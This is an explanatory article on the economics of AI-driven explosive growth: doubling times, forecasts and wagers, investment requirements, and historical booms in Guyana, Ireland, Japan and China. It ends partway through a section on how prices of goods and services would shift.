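# What 20 to 30 percent annual economic growth would mean for everyday life

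## How fast is 20 to 30 percent a year, and who expects it?

Economic growth is the yearly increase in what an economy produces. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century and a half. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to International Business Times' *The AI Boom is Fueling the Global Economy* (2026). Some AI researchers and company leaders think advanced AI could push growth to tens of percent a year, which would double an economy about every three years. Most economists expect far less, at least for the next decade or two.

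### What the number measures

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the money value of everything an economy produces in a year, from bread to surgery. Rising prices alone can increase it, so real GDP corrects for price changes. If a country bakes a million loaves at $2 one year and a million loaves at $3 the next, the dollar value of its bread output rises by half, but its real output stays the same. GDP per person, which is GDP divided by the population, is a better guide to living standards, but it is an average and can rise while many households are no better off. The GDP of the whole world is usually called gross world product.

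Growth compounds, because each year's increase comes on top of all the earlier ones. An economy that produces 100 this year and grows by 25 percent a year will produce 125 next year, then 156, then 195, then 244. The doubling time is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of one plus the growth rate, or 3.1 years at 25 percent.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 30 years |
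|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times today's | 1.8 times today's |
| 20 percent | 3.8 years | 6.2 times | 237 times |
| 25 percent | 3.1 years | 9.3 times | 808 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | about 2,600 times |

Small differences in the growth rate produce very large differences in the last column. No growth rate in the historical record comes close to those in the lower three rows. Outside the Beltway quotes figures from *The Economist* showing that the world economy grew by an average of 0.1 percent a year in the seventeen centuries before 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, and 2.8 percent in the 20th century. Growth of 2.8 percent a year multiplies output by about 16 in a hundred years, while growth of 25 percent a year does so in about twelve and a half.

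In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) advise readers to decide how much richer they expect people to be in fifteen years, and then work out the growth rate this implies. "Twice as rich" is a bold forecast, but it implies growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. At 25 percent, people would be 28 times as rich, and a household with $60,000 a year today would have $1.7 million a year at today's prices if its income kept pace with output. Moll and Imas add that growth would pick up gradually, so reaching a given level would take faster growth in the later years. If the economy grows at 2 percent for the first five years, it needs almost 25 percent a year for the next ten to end up ten times as rich.

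This test is a good way to find out whether people mean the growth rates they mention. It is weaker evidence about the future, because everyone's sense of a plausible level comes from living with growth of 2 or 3 percent. In 1900, a sixteenfold increase in world output by 2000 would probably have seemed implausible too.

### Where the figure comes from

The range of 20 to 30 percent comes from Ajeya Cotra's definition of "transformative AI" as AI that makes gross world product grow by roughly that much a year, about ten times the present rate. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), Cotra put the chance of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Those are high odds for something so strange, and Davidson, Cotra's colleague at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, set out to see whether economics gave strong reasons to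 dismiss them.

Davidson defined "explosive growth" as at least 30 percent a year and found it plausible by 2100 but far from certain. Part of the argument is that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 percent within decades. But a curve that fits the long record well also predicts infinite output by 2047, so the pattern can't be taken literally. For the near future, Davidson gave more weight to the steady 2 percent growth of the last 150 years because the data are newer and better. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, experts gave a mean estimate of 2.1 percent annual growth per person through 2100, but the survey had no questions about advanced AI.

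In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) kept the 30 percent threshold but required world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out rebounds from disasters. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against placing much confidence in that estimate. The 30 percent figure has always been a threshold, chosen because it is ten times the growth people are used to, and there is no special reason why explosive growth would settle at 25 percent instead of 12 or 40.

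### Who forecasts what

People in and around the AI companies give the highest growth forecasts, several of which Moll and Imas collect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could bring growth of about 10 to 15 percent a year. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner projects growth reaching "30%/year and beyond" in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the remark. Moll and Imas interpret it as growth of 100 percent a year. That may be uncharitable, because Douglas doesn't say how long each doubling would take, and an economy growing at 25 percent a year would double three times in the decade.

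Most published economic estimates are far lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists them by how much AI would add to annual growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimates 0.07 percentage points, the Penn Wharton Budget Model 0.15, the OECD 0.4 to 1.3 for the most exposed rich countries, and Goldman Sachs 1.5. By contrast, Korinek and Suh get growth of about 18 percent a year in a scenario where AI can do all work within 20 years. The gap between Acemoglu's estimate and theirs comes mostly from how many tasks they assume AI will take over, and has little to do with economic theory. Acemoglu assumed in 2024 that AI would profitably take over 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assumed it would eventually take over all of them.

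Forecasts from a broad sample of people cluster far below 20 to 30 percent. From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual US growth in every group, including employees of AI companies, compared with about 2 percent in standard official and private forecasts. The typical employee of an AI company therefore did not expect 30 percent growth, at least as of last winter.

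The survey also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which by 2030 AI would run companies as well as a competent chief executive and robots would do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, and that the median economist still expected only 3.5 percent growth if it happened. Their 80 percent range for 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. Some cited slow adoption, some the years it takes to build power plants and chip factories, and some the fact that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

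A few forecasts fall in the middle. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5 percent annual growth is a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. The economist Gad Levanon expects the US economy to grow 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if it avoids a recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). On a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, staff who had publicly forecast 10 percent growth by 2035 joked that economists would call the number insanely high and AI people would call it insanely low.

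### Why growth models allow it

Moll and Imas acknowledge that growth theory sets no upper limit on how fast an economy can grow. In the textbook account, an economy makes its output from labor, capital (machines, buildings, computers) and technology. A society can always build more machines by setting aside part of what it produces. But if the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less than the one before, because the workers eventually have as many machines as they can use. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth going, and the long-run pace depends on the number of workers and the state of technology, which both grow slowly. Davidson argues that until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in the richer countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth settled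 at its present rate.

Machines that can do the workers' jobs would bring the loop back, since a society could build them as fast as it could pay for them, without needing a worker for each one. Growth then equals the share of output that people reinvest, times the yearly output from each dollar of machines, minus the rate at which machines wear out. If people reinvest 30 percent, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 25 percent a year for as long as those numbers hold. In a more careful version of this calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that computing power equal to one human brain costs about $15,000, and found that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if society saved about a fifth of it, a normal rate for a Western country. This assumes that technology stays the same. If AI also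 does research, new ideas raise output, the extra output pays for more AI researchers, and the growth rate itself rises over time.

### What would have to go right

Imas runs economic research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, and both authors think that the explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. They doubt only that it will soon show up as double-digit growth in GDP. For that, they argue, five assumptions must all hold:

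1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or services they want from a human being.
3. Somebody is there to buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a great deal of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology takes off as a result.

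Earlier technologies spread slowly, which supports doubts about rapid automation. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) says electricity took about 40 years to spread and computers about 20. It also argues that AI, unlike electric motors, could handle some of the work that slows its own adoption, such as regulatory compliance. That would help more in an insurance office than on a building site.

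Growth economists question the assumption about spending most. As machines make some things cheap, spending and workers shift toward whatever machines can't do well (the Baumol effect), and the slow part of the economy increasingly limits overall growth. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that even with nearly complete automation, growth can stay steady if the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links. According to the essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they project that output will be only about 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. The essay criticizes their model for containing almost nothing specific to AI and says it would have looked familiar ten years ago. In another illustration, described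 on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), replacing all cognitive labor, which makes up half of all inputs to production, raises GDP by 19 percent, spread over decades.

Epoch AI had tested this kind of objection a year earlier with a simulation called GATE, and the results surprised its researchers. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth could pass 20 percent a year once AI had automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and 30 percent a year once it had automated 50 to 70 percent. The researchers then made the assumptions more pessimistic, so that AI developers captured only part of the value they created, investors were unsure how far automation could go, and workers who lost their tasks could not move to others. At 40 percent automation, growth was still 12 percent a year, about what the fastest-growing East Asian economies reached in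 the 20th century.

One side estimates a total gain of 19 percent and the other estimates growth of 20 percent every year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how badly a shortage of one task holds up the rest. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ, which is negative when tasks depend on each other and more negative when the bottlenecks are tighter. In the simplest formula of this kind, making half of all tasks free and unlimited multiplies output by 2 to the power of 1/|ρ|. Output nearly triples with Epoch's default of −0.65, but rises by only 19 percent with −4, as in the pessimistic illustration. Any estimate of ρ has to come from economies in which machines did far less than half the work, so neither side can be very sure of its number. The results also differ because GATE allows the stock of AI workers to grow very quickly, which a one-off calculation leaves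 out.

GATE has problems too. Its default run had the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model leaves out the robots needed for manual work and the time firms take to adopt new technology. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

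The remaining assumptions matter less. The fear that nobody will be left to buy the output goes back at least to the writer Martin Ford. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes his argument that workers and customers are the same people, so an economy that stops paying wages loses its market. Businesses that sell to wage earners would fail, but the economy could still grow as long as the owners of the machines spend their income on building more machines, as the growth models assume. Cyberattacks would have to wipe out a fifth of output every year to cancel growth of 25 percent, though the fear of them could slow adoption well before losses reached that level.

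Explosive growth may not need AI to automate research. Erdil and Besiroglu got growth above 30 percent while holding technology constant, and GATE also has no general technological progress. Automated research would certainly help. The economist Phil Trammell said in a conversation with Epoch AI that it would bring really fast growth, but he had one reservation. Firms innovate because they expect to profit for a while before a competitor overtakes them, and if inventions come too quickly, no firm has time to earn back the cost.

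Moll and Imas probably have the stronger argument about the next ten years, because so much would have to change at once, much of it physical. They don't address 2080 or 2100, so their view of the 2030s is compatible with Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds for the century.

Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 against explosive growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have staked $60,000 on the other side. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and Ho win unless real US GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, MacAskill's side of the bet makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of such a year above 20 percent. The terms count only human beings as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. *A Big Bet on Explosive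 AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll.

A single year of 15 percent growth would be a much milder event than a decade at 25 percent, yet the people betting on it still wanted long odds. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes another wager, on the stricter definition, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if, in any one year before 2043, gross world product exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent or world energy use jumps by that much.

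### Two kinds of fast-growing economy

Much of this dispute depends on whether any work remains that only people can do, as do most questions about daily life at 25 percent growth.

In a labor-limited economy, some valued work still needs people. Factories may make a hundred times as many cars, but a nursery whose parents insist on human carers must still find people to do the work. People's time stays scarce as everything else becomes plentiful, and this limits growth unless automation keeps spreading to tasks that used to need a person. Potlogea and Ho's results suggest that such an economy could grow by 20 percent a year for a while. Sustaining that rate for thirty years would be much harder, because the tasks that still need people limit growth more as the rest of the economy expands.

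In a fully automated economy, machines can do all the work that production needs, including research, construction and the repair of other machines. Output can then grow without more human labor. Its growth is limited by how quickly machines can build machines, how much energy and land there is, and what governments permit. The thirty-year column of the table applies mostly to this kind of economy. In the labor-limited economy, people can still sell work that no machine can do, and they pay a lot for other people's work. Once production is fully automated, it no longer needs their work, and a household without property has to get its share of an 808-fold increase in output in some way other than selling labor.

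## How much of the growth would households notice?

Households could not consume all of the extra output, because some of it would have to be invested to produce the growth. Economists divide GDP mainly into consumption, which is what people use now (food, rent, haircuts, phone contracts), and investment, which goes toward producing more later (machines, power stations, research). A $10 billion data center adds as much to GDP as $10 billion of family holidays, but only the holidays benefit households that year.

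At today's growth rates, consumption and output rise at about the same pace, so few people need to distinguish between them. But growth of 25 percent a year may require so much investment that little output is left to consume, and households might then notice little of the boom.

### What steady growth costs

In rich countries today, machines and buildings are worth roughly three times what the economy produces in a year. If that ratio stayed fixed, an economy that produces 100 a year with capital worth 300 would need capital worth 375 to produce 125 next year. It would have to add 75 and spend another 15 replacing the 5 percent of its capital that wears out. That investment of 90 would leave 10 for everyone to live on this year.

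The formula for growth without a labor bottleneck, turned round, gives the investment that any growth rate needs:

investment as a share of output = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × (capital ÷ yearly output)

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out in a year, and the table below keeps it at 5 percent.

| Capital, in years of output | Investment at 2 percent growth | Investment at 10 percent growth | Investment at 25 percent growth | Left to consume at 25 percent growth |
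|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 percent of output | 45 percent | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 14 percent | 30 percent | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 | 7 percent | 15 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |
| 0.5 | 3.5 percent | 7.5 percent | 15 percent | 85 percent |

The formula fits real countries fairly well. In the top row, 21 percent is about what rich countries invest, and 45 percent is about what China invested around 2010, when it was growing by 10 percent a year. In that row, where capital is worth three years of output, growth can't exceed 28 percent even if people consume nothing.

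A country that moved from 2 to 25 percent growth along the top row would have to cut its consumption by about seven eighths, from 79 percent of output to 10 percent. Consumption would then grow by 25 percent a year, like everything else, and return to its old level after a little more than nine years. It is hard to imagine any population agreeing to this. If capital were worth only one year of output, people would give up about a tenth of their consumption and have it back in just over six months. So 25 percent growth is only really tolerable if the ratio of capital to output falls a long way.

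### What could bring the ratio down

Most of the capital in a rich country is buildings and roads, which produce little each year for what they cost. A house that costs $300,000 to build and would rent for $20,000 a year would take fifteen years to earn back its cost. But a computer that matched a human brain and did the work of somebody earning $60,000 a year would earn back its cost in three months, at Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000. The economy's ratio of capital to annual output would fall as machines like that made up more of the capital stock.

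Automation would also let firms use their equipment for more hours a week. A factory that runs one eight-hour shift five days a week uses its machines for 40 of the 168 hours. Without workers, it could run them nearly all the time and make about four times as much, as long as it could get the materials and sell the goods. If robots build robots, machines should also get cheaper relative to the things they make, so the same amount of saving would buy more capacity.

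Other factors would raise the share of output that has to be invested. Equipment wears out or goes out of date faster than buildings. If an economy loses 20 percent of its capital every year instead of 5, it has to invest 45 percent of output to grow 25 percent a year, even with capital worth only one year of output. Building quickly also costs extra. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper for Epoch AI's simulation, includes this as a cost that rises with the square of the pace. A society that adds an amount I to a capital stock K within a year pays I + aI²/2K, where a is roughly the number of years in which it could double the stock without serious strain. If a is two years, growth of 25 percent plus replacement of 5 percent costs 39 percent of the capital stock each year instead of 30. An economy with capital worth one year of output could afford that, but one with capital worth three years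 would have to invest 117 percent of its output, which is impossible.

For these reasons, a fast-growing economy might expand housing last. Suppose 2 percent of the housing stock wears out each year. At the building costs in the example above, expanding the stock by 25 percent a year would then cost about four times the total yearly rent of all homes in the country. If housing makes up an eighth of output, that is half of total output. Robots might make building homes much cheaper, but until they do, it would be cheaper to reach 25 percent growth by building chips and factories. A society could grow that fast with most people still living in the same houses.

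### How much would people choose to invest?

GATE is an attempt to work this out for AI. In the simulation, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and AI research. The planner tries to maximize a representative household's consumption over its whole future, giving less weight to later consumption.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, reports that spending on computing hardware may pass 10 percent of world GDP, about fifty times its level at the time. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, which Epoch AI lists among the model's unrealistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho report investment of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24 percent of world output, and their more pessimistic assumptions about developers and investors lower that only to around 15 percent. The planner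 invests this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and under full automation much of that income would go to the owners of the machines.

For a household, the timing of growth matters as much as the amount. In the simulation, the spending produces little in the early years, and much of it replaces investment in conventional capital. People would therefore see many data centers going up at first, and fewer of the ordinary projects the same money could have paid for. Growth then speeds up over roughly a decade to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3 percent.

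GATE's results are a better guide to how much investment might be worthwhile than to how much anyone will invest. The model has no wages, prices or interest rates, and a planner makes the decisions for its single household. Real investors have so far been far more cautious than the planner. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports, in a headline result from June 2026, that the AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP. That is a large increase for a few years, but far short of a fiftyfold one.

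### Guyana's oil boom

Small economies have grown this fast, and they offer some evidence of what happens to the people in them. Guyana, a South American country of about 800,000 people, began pumping oil at the end of 2019. The IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) puts real growth at an average of 47 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, enough to triple output in three years. The World Bank's *Guyana* shows growth slowing to 15.4 percent in 2025 and projects 16 to 24 percent a year through 2028. These growth figures are uncertain. The Inter-American Development Bank puts 2025 growth at 19.3 percent, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's summary of its report.

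Most of this growth happened at sea, on floating platforms that need few workers. The terms for the main oil field let the oil companies keep up to three quarters of the oil to recover their costs before anyone shares a profit, and in 2024 the government's entire revenue was only 15 percent of GDP. The rest of the economy made up about 35 percent of GDP that year and grew by 13 percent. That growth rate, which is very fast by any normal standard, is probably a better guide to what Guyanese people lived through.

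Work became easier to find in Guyana. Unemployment fell from 14.5 percent in the third quarter of 2021 to 6.8 percent three years later, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's report, and *Guyana's Unemployment Falls to 6.2% as Food Prices Climb* (Martinez, 2026) puts the government's latest figure at 6.2 percent. The IMF found that many employers were short of workers and that annual pay rises were in the low double digits. Prices rose by 2.9 percent in 2024, so people who got those raises were better off. The last detailed wage data show smaller gains, but they cover 2017 to 2021, mostly before the boom. Average hourly pay rose by 17 to 19 percent over those four years while prices rose by 12 percent, a real gain of 4 to 7 percent.

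According to the World Bank, food prices rose an average of 6.6 percent in 2025, compared with 3.5 percent for prices overall. This hits poor families hardest because they spend a larger share of their income on food. It is unclear how much of the increase the boom caused, since the IMF had earlier attributed rising food prices partly to floods and the world market. People on fixed incomes could buy less food than the year before, though a 12 percent raise would have more than covered the increase.

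The most visible change was public works. Capital spending (roads, bridges, schools, power plants) rose from 21.8 percent of the government's budget in 2019 to 53.8 percent in 2024. The government also made university free and gave about 600,000 adults a one-off payment of 100,000 Guyanese dollars, or about US$480. This was small compared with GDP per person, which had reached about $31,000, and the payments together cost 1.2 percent of GDP. Bank lending to households also rose by 22 percent in 2024, mainly for homes and cars.

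Nobody knows what happened to poverty in Guyana, because nobody surveyed household living standards during the three years when it had the fastest growth in the world. World Bank figures show the share of people living on less than $5.50 a day falling from 60.9 percent in 2006 to 48.4 percent in 2019, before the oil money arrived. Americas Quarterly lists a poverty rate of 58 percent for 2023, using a line of $6.85 a day, and opposition politicians have often quoted that number. According to the Department of Public Information's *Min Singh slams ‘misleading claims’ on poverty levels during budget debates*, Finance Minister Ashni Singh replied that the figure rests on data from 2016 to 2018. Singh has an obvious interest in the matter, but the IMF also dates the last household survey to 2019. IMF staff believe that cash transfers since 2022 have reduced poverty, which seems likely given the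 jobs and the raises.

Guyana could draw on foreign financing and imports, which a whole world growing at 25 percent could not do. Foreign companies paid for the oil platforms, so Guyanese households didn't have to cut consumption to finance them. Anyone in Guyana with money could also buy a car or a refrigerator from countries that already mass-produced them.

### Ireland's 26 percent

Ireland's growth in 2015 was close to the standard case of 25 percent. The Central Statistics Office's *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016) put real GDP growth at 26.3 percent, a rate no rich country had recorded before. The earlier estimate was 7.8 percent. People in Ireland may not have noticed the growth, because personal consumption rose by only 4.5 percent that year and employment by 2.6 percent. The volume of retail sales rose by 8.2 percent.

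A parliamentary answer, Oireachtas (2016), attributes Ireland's growth to a small number of large multinational firms. Some had their headquarters in Ireland and paid factories abroad to make products that counted in Ireland's trade figures without ever entering the country. Others had moved intellectual property to Ireland, which makes the income from their patents count as Irish output even if the inventors and customers are all elsewhere.

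Net national income gives a more realistic picture because it leaves out profits that belong to foreigners and subtracts the wear and tear on capital. According to the Central Statistics Office, GDP at current prices rose from €193.2 billion to €255.8 billion. Net national income rose 6.5 percent, from €133.6 billion to €142.3 billion, which is good growth for a country recovering from a banking crisis.

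An AI model is also intellectual property, and a company can move it from one country to another more easily than a factory. A small country that persuaded a leading AI company to register its models there could report growth like Ireland's with little change in how its households live. Ireland's growth in 2015 would have passed the 15 percent threshold in the bet between Moll and MacAskill's side, though the United States is too big for a few companies' paperwork to have that effect. Such moves can't raise growth for the world as a whole, because other countries lose whatever output one country gains from them.

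### When fast growth did reach homes

Japan's economy grew by a little over 9 percent a year from the mid-1950s to 1973, and people could see the growth in their own homes. In government surveys, about one urban household in ten had a refrigerator in 1960. Half of households had one by 1965 and nearly nine in ten by 1970. Color television spread even faster, from almost no households in 1966 to about a quarter in 1970 and three quarters in 1973. Car ownership rose more slowly, from about 9 percent of households in 1965 to 22 percent in 1970 and 37 percent in 1973.

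Over those eighteen years Japan's output grew about fivefold. An economy growing 25 percent a year would grow that much in a little over seven years. A family without a refrigerator when a child starts primary school could own a color television and a car by the time the child leaves.

Chinese cities went through a similar change a generation later, when the economy was growing about 10 percent a year. Urban households had about 7 refrigerators per hundred in 1985, 42 in 1990 and 80 in 2000. Rural households still had only about 12 per hundred in 2000, after two decades of some of the fastest growth in history. Household consumption also shrank as a share of output throughout this period, to little more than a third by 2010, because the country was investing so much. Consumption still rose quickly because output grew faster than that share fell.

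So growth at well under half the standard rate can transform ordinary life within a decade or two. Why would growth of 25 percent do less?

Japan could grow quickly partly because its companies could make products that had already been invented elsewhere. American companies had spent decades working out how to make refrigerators, televisions and cars cheaply, and Japanese firms could license the designs, copy them and improve on them. Japanese families had seen American homes in films and knew what they wanted to buy. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, also distinguishes this catch-up growth from growth in the richest economies. Japan, China and South Korea kept up growth of around 7 percent for long periods while catching up with richer countries, but the richest economies have never sustained anything close to that rate.

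A rich household already has a refrigerator and doesn't want several more. Once most people own the goods that exist, growth has to come from better goods, new goods or more services. Someone has to invent and test the new products and persuade people to want them. AI could speed up the inventing, perhaps enormously, but it would have a harder time shortening a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years. An economy growing at 25 percent a year would roughly triple in that time.

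The world could grow quickly for years just by making more of what already exists. Output per person in the United States is three to four times the world average, adjusted for price differences, so the world could grow at 25 percent a year for five or six years just by giving everyone what Americans have now. Within a rich country, a family on $60,000 a year would take about ten years at that rate to reach $600,000, and it could spend the extra income on things families at that level already buy. Some of these, such as other people's time and houses in good locations, can't be had by everyone at once, but much of the rest is ordinary goods that factories could make more of. For the first decade, then, a lack of new inventions gives less reason than it seems to expect homes to stay the same.

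### What GDP leaves out

Even if the output did reach households, GDP would measure it poorly. A robot might cost $20,000, last five years and do cooking and cleaning that a family would otherwise pay $30,000 a year for. GDP would include the $20,000 but not the $150,000 of housework the robot does over those five years, because the family produces it for itself. If the family used to employ a housekeeper, GDP would fall when the robot took over, since the housekeeper's wages would no longer be counted. Statisticians make an exception for housing by adding an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes. They make no such estimate for washing machines, and under the present rules they wouldn't make one for robots.

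Free services raise the same problem. If someone stops paying an accountant $400 and has a free AI model do their tax return instead, they lose nothing as long as the return is right, but GDP is $400 smaller until they spend the money on something else. Much of what AI does for households could go uncounted in this way, including advice, tutoring, translation, entertainment, and a second opinion on a rash.

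New products cause a different error. To correct GDP for inflation, statisticians compare each product's price with its price in the previous period, but a new drug has no previous price. If the drug cures a disease that no amount of money could cure the year before, its price has in effect fallen from infinity to $1,000 a course, but the statistics include only the drug's sales. The more of the growth comes from new products, the more of these gains go uncounted.

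Improvements in existing products can push the figures in either direction. When a computer doubles in speed and its price stays the same, statisticians may count that as more output, because each dollar now buys more computing. This is reasonable, but very rapid progress in chips can then add a lot to measured growth before anyone outside a data center is better off. The effect is limited because each product's growth counts in proportion to what people spend on it. If computing makes up 2 percent of spending, doubling computing output adds about 2 percentage points to growth. Harford points out that another doubling of farm productivity would barely register in GDP, for much the same reason. For measured growth to reach 25 percent, a country has to produce much more of the things it spends most of its money on.

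GDP also leaves out free time. If machines let everyone work half as many hours for the same pay, GDP would not grow, even though many people would feel their lives had greatly improved.

On balance, these problems probably cause measured growth to understate how much life is changing, at least where AI works directly for households. An error of a given size would matter less at 25 percent growth than it does now, because one percentage point a year is half of today's growth and a twenty-fifth of 25 percent growth. But errors would likely get bigger as products changed faster, and a statistical office that takes a year to add a new product to its price index would always be using an out-of-date list.

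### How long could homes stay the same?

It seems quite plausible that households would notice little benefit from the first few years of rapid growth in a boom. Builders have to finish the power plants and chip factories before anyone can use their output, and paying for them could leave less money for consumer goods.

A delay of a decade is much harder to produce. Suppose a country puts a growing share of its output into machines, so that consumption falls from 79 to 40 percent of output over six years. That shift toward investment would be bigger and faster than China's. Yet if output grows by 25 percent a year, consumption still rises by almost 12 percent a year, which is more than Japan averaged during its boom. The wait could last nine years only in an economy that always needed capital worth about three years of output, and households would be much poorer than before for most of that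 time.

If capital is worth only one year of output, investment takes 30 percent of output and leaves 70 percent for other uses. Homes could then look the same only if that 70 percent went to someone other than the typical household. A government might spend it on weapons. The owners of the machines might spend it on themselves, or invest it in more machines and grow faster than 25 percent. Owners would find this difficult in a labor-limited economy because they would have to bid for workers, as Guyana's employers did. Shenzhen's growth also depended on workers, who needed somewhere to live, and at about 20 percent a year it turned a small border town into a city of millions. In a fully automated economy, owners could do either, and how much households noticed would depend on how income was divided between workers and owners.

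But as the economy grows, it becomes harder to explain how households could be left out. Guyana's cash payment took 1.2 percent of GDP. If a government collected and paid out that share every year while the economy grew by 25 percent annually, the yearly payment would equal today's entire annual output after twenty years and more than nine times that after thirty. Homes would look the same by then only if the people who controlled the output shared less than 1 percent of it.

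## Which things would become cheap, and which expensive?

If a household's income kept pace with 25 percent annual growth, a television would take a smaller share of that income every year, while an evening of babysitting might take the same share as it does today. The central bank would largely determine whether the money price of either rose or fell.

### Money prices

Average prices depend on how fast total spending grows compared with output. If output grows by 25 percent in a year and spending grows by only 5 percent, average prices fall by 16 percent. For prices to rise by 2 percent, the target of the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, spending would have to grow by 27.5 percent. Growth of 25 percent is therefore compatible with inflation, deflation or steady prices. Central banks influence spending mainly through interest rates, because people and firms borrow and spend more when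 rates are low. The Fed's chairman, Warsh (2026), called price stability "not self-executing" in *In Our Time* and said that delivering it was the Fed's job, at a time when inflation was 3.7 percent.

The AI boom has so far pushed some prices up. According to Axios' *Warsh* (2026), Warsh told senators in July 2026 that it was raising chip prices and would probably raise measured prices over the following year. He said it was "up to the Federal Reserve" whether this became inflation. Computer prices had been falling for decades, but they rose almost 6 percent between July and October, based on monthly figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

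Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, explains why faster growth can raise inflation at first. Higher productivity cuts costs, but people who expect to be richer spend and borrow more before the extra output exists. If the improvement is brief, the lower costs tend to outweigh the extra demand, and inflation falls. If it lasts, demand can grow faster than supply unless the central bank raises interest rates. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed argues that a boom everyone expects calls for more vigilance about inflation than a surprise one (Axios, *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*, 2026). People would almost certainly come to expect 25 percent growth if it continued for several years.

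A central bank can't do much about relative prices, though. If a haircut costs a tenth as much as a television, doubling the money in circulation may double both prices, but the haircut will still cost a tenth as much. That ratio depends on how much work and machinery each takes.

### What households buy

The weights in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index show how American households divide their spending, which falls roughly into three groups.

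| Kind of spending | Share of the budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, energy and networks | 38 percent | groceries, cars, clothes, gasoline, phone service |
| Housing | 35 percent | rent, and the estimated rent of homeowners |
| Other services | 27 percent | restaurant meals, doctors, childcare, haircuts, insurance |

The goods would probably get cheaper fastest, because machines already do much of the work of producing them. Housing is mixed, because robots could put up buildings but couldn't create more good locations. Beachfront land, original paintings and seats at a cup final are also in fixed supply, so their prices would tend to rise with bidders' incomes. Most of the other services consist of people's time. Excluding car insurance, airline tickets and water bills, these services make up a little over a fifth of the budget, although the index leaves out the medical care that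 employers and governments pay for.

Relative prices have long been moving in this direction. Since the early 1980s, the price of services in the index has risen to 4.4 times its old level, while the price of durable goods such as cars and furniture has risen to only 1.2 times. Over those 43 years, services have therefore become about 3.5 times as expensive relative to durable goods. If goods production improved by 25 percent a year and services stayed as they were, the same shift would take less than six years.

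### The price of a haircut

Suppose a customer earns $30 an hour, a haircut costs $30 and a television costs $300. The haircut costs one hour's pay and the television costs ten. Ten years later, the television industry makes 9.3 times as many sets per hour of work, and wages everywhere have risen by the same factor. Hairdressers' pay has risen too, because they would otherwise leave for jobs paying 9.3 times what they used to earn.

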